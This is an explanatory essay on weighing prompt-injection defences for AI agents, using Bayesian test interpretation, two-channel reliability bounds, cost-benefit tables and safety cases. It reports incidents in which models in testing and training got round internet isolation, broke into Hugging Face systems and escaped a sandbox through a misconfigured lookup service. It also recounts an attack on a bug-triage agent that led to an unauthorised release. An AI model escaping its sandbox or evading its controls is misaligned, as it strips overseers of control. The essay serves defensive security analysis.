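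OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. This strengthens the case for better models, because a false refund claim or a misleading summary may involve no forbidden tool call. A model with good judgement might catch such an attack even when a rule would allow it.

However, a model's judgement alone gives uneven protection. TechRepublic reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks delivered directly in the chat, but attacks through tools and external content succeeded more often. Companies that take this position therefore add layers of protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists training the model to behave as intended, sandboxing, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring.

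Two incidents at OpenAI show why it wants more than one layer. Models exceeded their limits during testing and training without any injected text, but the incidents tested the same kind of control. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that in July 2026 models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, the sandbox failed when an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a badly configured address-lookup service. Monitoring, a separate layer, limited the damage by detecting this within 15 minutes. A person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work didn't stop for another two and a half hours.

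Layers may share a weakness, as two similar judge models do. The companies partly address this by including layers that don't depend on a model's judgement. OpenAI offers a Lockdown Mode that restricts outgoing network requests, although its security chief says the mode is "not meant for everyone" because it reduces functionality. Willison quotes Google's description of Gemini Spark, a personal agent that runs each task in a fresh, isolated virtual machine and never receives the user's credentials. During research, when a model's training is incomplete, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm.

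Willison and OpenAI therefore disagree less than they seem to. Willison accepts using a classifier rather than relying on tired humans, and OpenAI accepts deterministic limits for people at high risk. They differ mainly over how much usefulness ordinary users should give up to be protected against attacks that current tests rarely reproduce.

### How far a result should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine a design argument with a test result. The argument supplies the prior odds, which are the odds that the control works, judged before the test. The test supplies a likelihood ratio, and multiplying the two gives the new odds:

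new odds = prior odds × P(result if the control works) / P(result if it doesn't)

If the company is 95% sure of each of the five premises and its doubts are independent, it should be about 77% sure of all five together (0.95⁵). We can round this to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and compare a perfect control with a useless one.

| Result | Likelihood ratio, perfect to useless | 80% confidence becomes |
|---|---|---|
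| No successes in either arm, and the model never tried the harmful call | 1 | 80% |
| 0 of 100 with the control, where 2.83% are known to succeed without it | About 18 | 98.6% |
| 30 of 100 in both arms, all through the guarded channel | About 0.01 | 4% |

The first row shows the mail company's floor effect. A perfect control and a useless one were equally likely to produce this result, so it should not change the company's confidence in the control.

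In the second row, the company draws 100 texts at random from a collection like Cheng and Tsao's, of which 2.83% succeed against the undefended agent. The score with the control is again 0 of 100, but this time the company can expect that some of the texts would have worked without it. A perfect control would always produce this score and a useless one would produce it only 5.7% of the time, so the score is about 18 times as likely with a perfect control as with a useless one (1 divided by 0.057).

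In the third row, a perfect control should have stopped every attack. The ratio isn't zero because the table assumes a 1% chance that the control was accidentally off during the test. If the logs rule that out, the ratio falls further. The result is also evidence against the control being moderately effective. If the true success rate without a control is 30%, then 30 successes in 100 attacks are about 1,300 times more likely with a useless control than with one that stops half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

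The ratio of 18 to 1 is easy to overinterpret because it depends on what the company is comparing. Against a control that stops half of the attacks, the same result favours a perfect control by only about 4 to 1. The company also can't use the result to tell a perfect control from a filter that stops only these 100 texts. It knows from the design, not the score, that rewording an attack can't give the agent a sending tool it doesn't have.

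### A tested model beside a control that may be perfect

The design argument can also improve an estimate of how often the whole system fails. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) studies systems with two safeguards, either of which is enough to prevent an accident. The work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The station's main shutdown system had about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim it was fault-free, and it was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands (occasions on which it had to act). The backup was hard-wired and so simple that an engineer might plausibly claim it had no design faults.

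For an agent, the model takes the place of the complex channel and the control that of the simple one. Suppose the model obeys 2.83% of planted emails, and there is a 20% chance that the control has a flaw of any kind. Harm requires the model to obey and the control to be flawed. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that a flawed control fails every time the model does. Whether the control has a flaw is a fixed fact about its design, so it carries no information about whether the model will obey the next email. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

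P(harm) ≤ 0.0283 × 0.20 = 0.57%

Multiplying the failure rates of two classifiers doesn't give their joint failure rate, because the classifiers tend to fail on the same emails. The joint rate is that product plus a term for how much the emails that are hard for one are also hard for the other. The calculation for a possibly perfect control doesn't need that term, because it uses the probability that the control has any flaw instead of the rate at which it fails.

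People still have to estimate the 20%, and their doubts may be connected. An engineer who sees the model fail may wonder whether the team understood the threat at all, and so trust the control less. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability *C* that something defeats both safeguards at once, which makes the bound roughly *C* plus the product. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) returned to this dependence between beliefs, which the simple product doesn't account for.

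For nuclear systems, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that *C* could be as low as one in 100,000. An agent's developers would struggle to defend a figure that low. The coding tool Cline used an agent to sort bug reports. The agent had no access to the credentials for publishing new versions, but it shared a store of temporary files with the process that did, and an attacker went on to publish an unauthorised version. If the mail company allows a 1% chance of an overlooked connection like this, its bound rises from 0.57% to about 1.6%, and most of the risk comes from *C*.

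The bound also assumes that demands arrive at random, regardless of the control's flaws. That is reasonable for a reactor, but an attacker who discovers a flaw will write emails that exploit it and keep sending them until the model obeys. The flaw then makes the model more likely to fail on the email that matters, so the multiplication is no longer valid. If the attacker always eventually finds text that the model obeys, the risk is the 20% chance that a flaw exists.

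Even without such skill, a persistent attacker can get close to that figure. With 100 independent attempts at 2.83% each, the model obeys at least once with probability 94%, so the chance of harm is at most 19%. More emails cannot raise it above 20%, because in the other 80% of cases there is no flaw to find (ignoring *C*). A model that resists 99.43% of attacks has the same failure rate per email, but its chance of harm has no such ceiling.

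### What the control is worth

Whether to keep a control also depends on money. Suppose, using invented figures, that the company receives 100 attacks a year, that 0.5% would succeed without the control, and that each success costs $200,000. Without the control, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. If the company is 80% confident that all the premises are true, and assumes the control is worthless if any are false, the control saves an expected $80,000 a year.

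If attackers adapt and 20% of their attempts would succeed, the expected loss is $4 million and the control saves $3.2 million. The control is the same in both calculations, so its value depends heavily on *p*, which a new attack text or a new model can change overnight.

The cost is mostly lost work. The table shows how high the undefended success rate has to be before a control pays for itself.

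| Work the control prevents, per year | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|
| $2,000 | 0.01% |
| $100,000 | 0.6% |
| $500,000 | 3.1% |

Removing the reader's sending tool belongs in the first row because the coordinator can acknowledge the invitations instead. A strict dataflow policy that halves the usefulness of an assistant worth $1 million a year is more like the last row.

The mail company's null result shows that emails like those 100 probably succeed less than 3% of the time, though it doesn't show whether the control works. Against such emails, the $500,000 control would probably not pay for itself, but the $2,000 one easily could.

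An engineer who favours the expensive control would have to argue that attackers will adapt. With these figures, a 14% chance that they reach the 20% success rate is enough to justify the control. Herley would object that "attackers will adapt" can't be refuted without a time limit. The company can replace it with a checkable claim, for example that a hired team with two weeks and access to the system will get more than 3% of its attacks to work. A few dozen attacks are enough to tell a 0.5% success rate from 20%, though telling 0.5% from 0.6% would take tens of thousands.

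The estimated savings are too high if attackers can easily switch to a route the control doesn't cover. If the coordinator will send the login code as readily as the reader does, closing the reader's route may save almost nothing until the company also protects the coordinator.

### Safety cases

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power combine arguments and evidence in a document called a safety case. Littlewood and Rushby say it starts with the losses to be avoided and the tolerable rate of each. An argument then divides each claim into smaller ones until there is evidence for every part. For the mail company, the top claim might be that planted email causes the loss of a login code less than once in ten years.

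| Supporting claim | Evidence for it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The reader cannot send mail | Scripted calls on the installed system | One message that arrives |
| The coordinator rarely obeys text in a summary | Adaptive attacks, with an upper bound on their success rate | A success rate above the bound |
| No other tool can carry the code out | A review of every tool, and attempts to leak a fake code through each | A leak through a tool that the review passed |
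| Staff notice a leak within an hour | Drills with fake codes | A drill that nobody notices |

The format includes all three positions. The first claim rests on structure, the second on measurement, and the last concerns an added layer of defense. The right-hand column addresses Herley's objection by listing an observation that would overturn each claim. Separate rows also keep a strong proof of one claim from creating false confidence in a weak estimate for another.

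In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of AI capability adds complexity. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and two safety reviews, one before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. Those safety cases cover the training of powerful models, a much larger subject than one mail assistant, but a company can use the same format.

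A safety case depends on the honesty of the people who write it, and they usually want the project to go ahead. British nuclear regulators guard against overconfidence with a claim limit, which bars assessors from putting the probability of a fault common to all safeguards below one in 100,000, however good the evidence looks. A company could similarly refuse to count any agent control as more than, say, 95% certain.

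### When to keep, repair, retest or drop a control

The likelihood ratio measures how much a test result should change our confidence in the control, and the cost calculation shows whether that change matters. Together they give a rule for weighing the argument against the evidence.

| Decision | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Keep | The control refuses the harmful calls that reach it, and the expected saving exceeds the cost |
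| Repair | A harmful call gets through or around the control, and a fix would be worth its price |
| Retest | The result fits both a working control and a broken one, and a new result could change the decision |
| Drop | The cost exceeds the saving even at the success rate a capable attacker could reach, or the control fails and nobody can fix it affordably |

The second condition for retesting prevents much wasted work. The mail company doesn't need a larger benchmark before it removes the reader's sending tool, because removing it has so little downside that no plausible attack success rate would reverse the decision. A scripted call is enough to confirm that the tool is gone. An adaptive test is worth paying for in the case of the $500,000 policy, because attack success rates of 1% and 20% lead to opposite decisions.

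A company that finds 30 successful attacks in both arms should first check whether the control was on and whether the attacks went through it. If they did and the control allowed them, the company has to repair it or drop it. A repair doesn't automatically restore the earlier confidence in the control. Littlewood and Rushby hold that a single failure rules out any claim to perfection, so the repaired control needs a new argument and new tests. When Anthropic stopped its fetch tool from following links, the claim that no private data could leave through an address became more plausible, but it had also seemed plausible before the change.

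The rule is harder to apply when no result could prove the claim about a control wrong. Suppose a vendor offers the company a gateway for $40,000 a year that "strengthens the agent's defences against sophisticated attackers". In a trial, 30 of 100 attacks succeed with the gateway and 30 without it. The vendor replies that those attackers weren't sophisticated. If every attack had failed in both arms, the vendor could have said that the gateway would prove its worth in a real emergency. Because no result would count against the claim, none can count in its favour, and the trial gives the company no reason to change its confidence in the gateway.

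Under the rule, the company should ask the vendor to name one call that the gateway will refuse but the existing system will allow. If the vendor says "any message containing a login code", the company can test the gateway with one such message, then with another in which the code is disguised. Even if the gateway fails the second test, the company will have a specific claim that it can value, correct or reject.

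If the vendor can't name such a call, the company should drop the gateway. This might be a mistake, because a measure can have value even if nobody can test it, as Herley concedes about password rules. But the same reasoning would justify buying every product with an equally vague description, and the company can't afford them all. It can also reverse the decision if the vendor later makes a claim that a test could refute.
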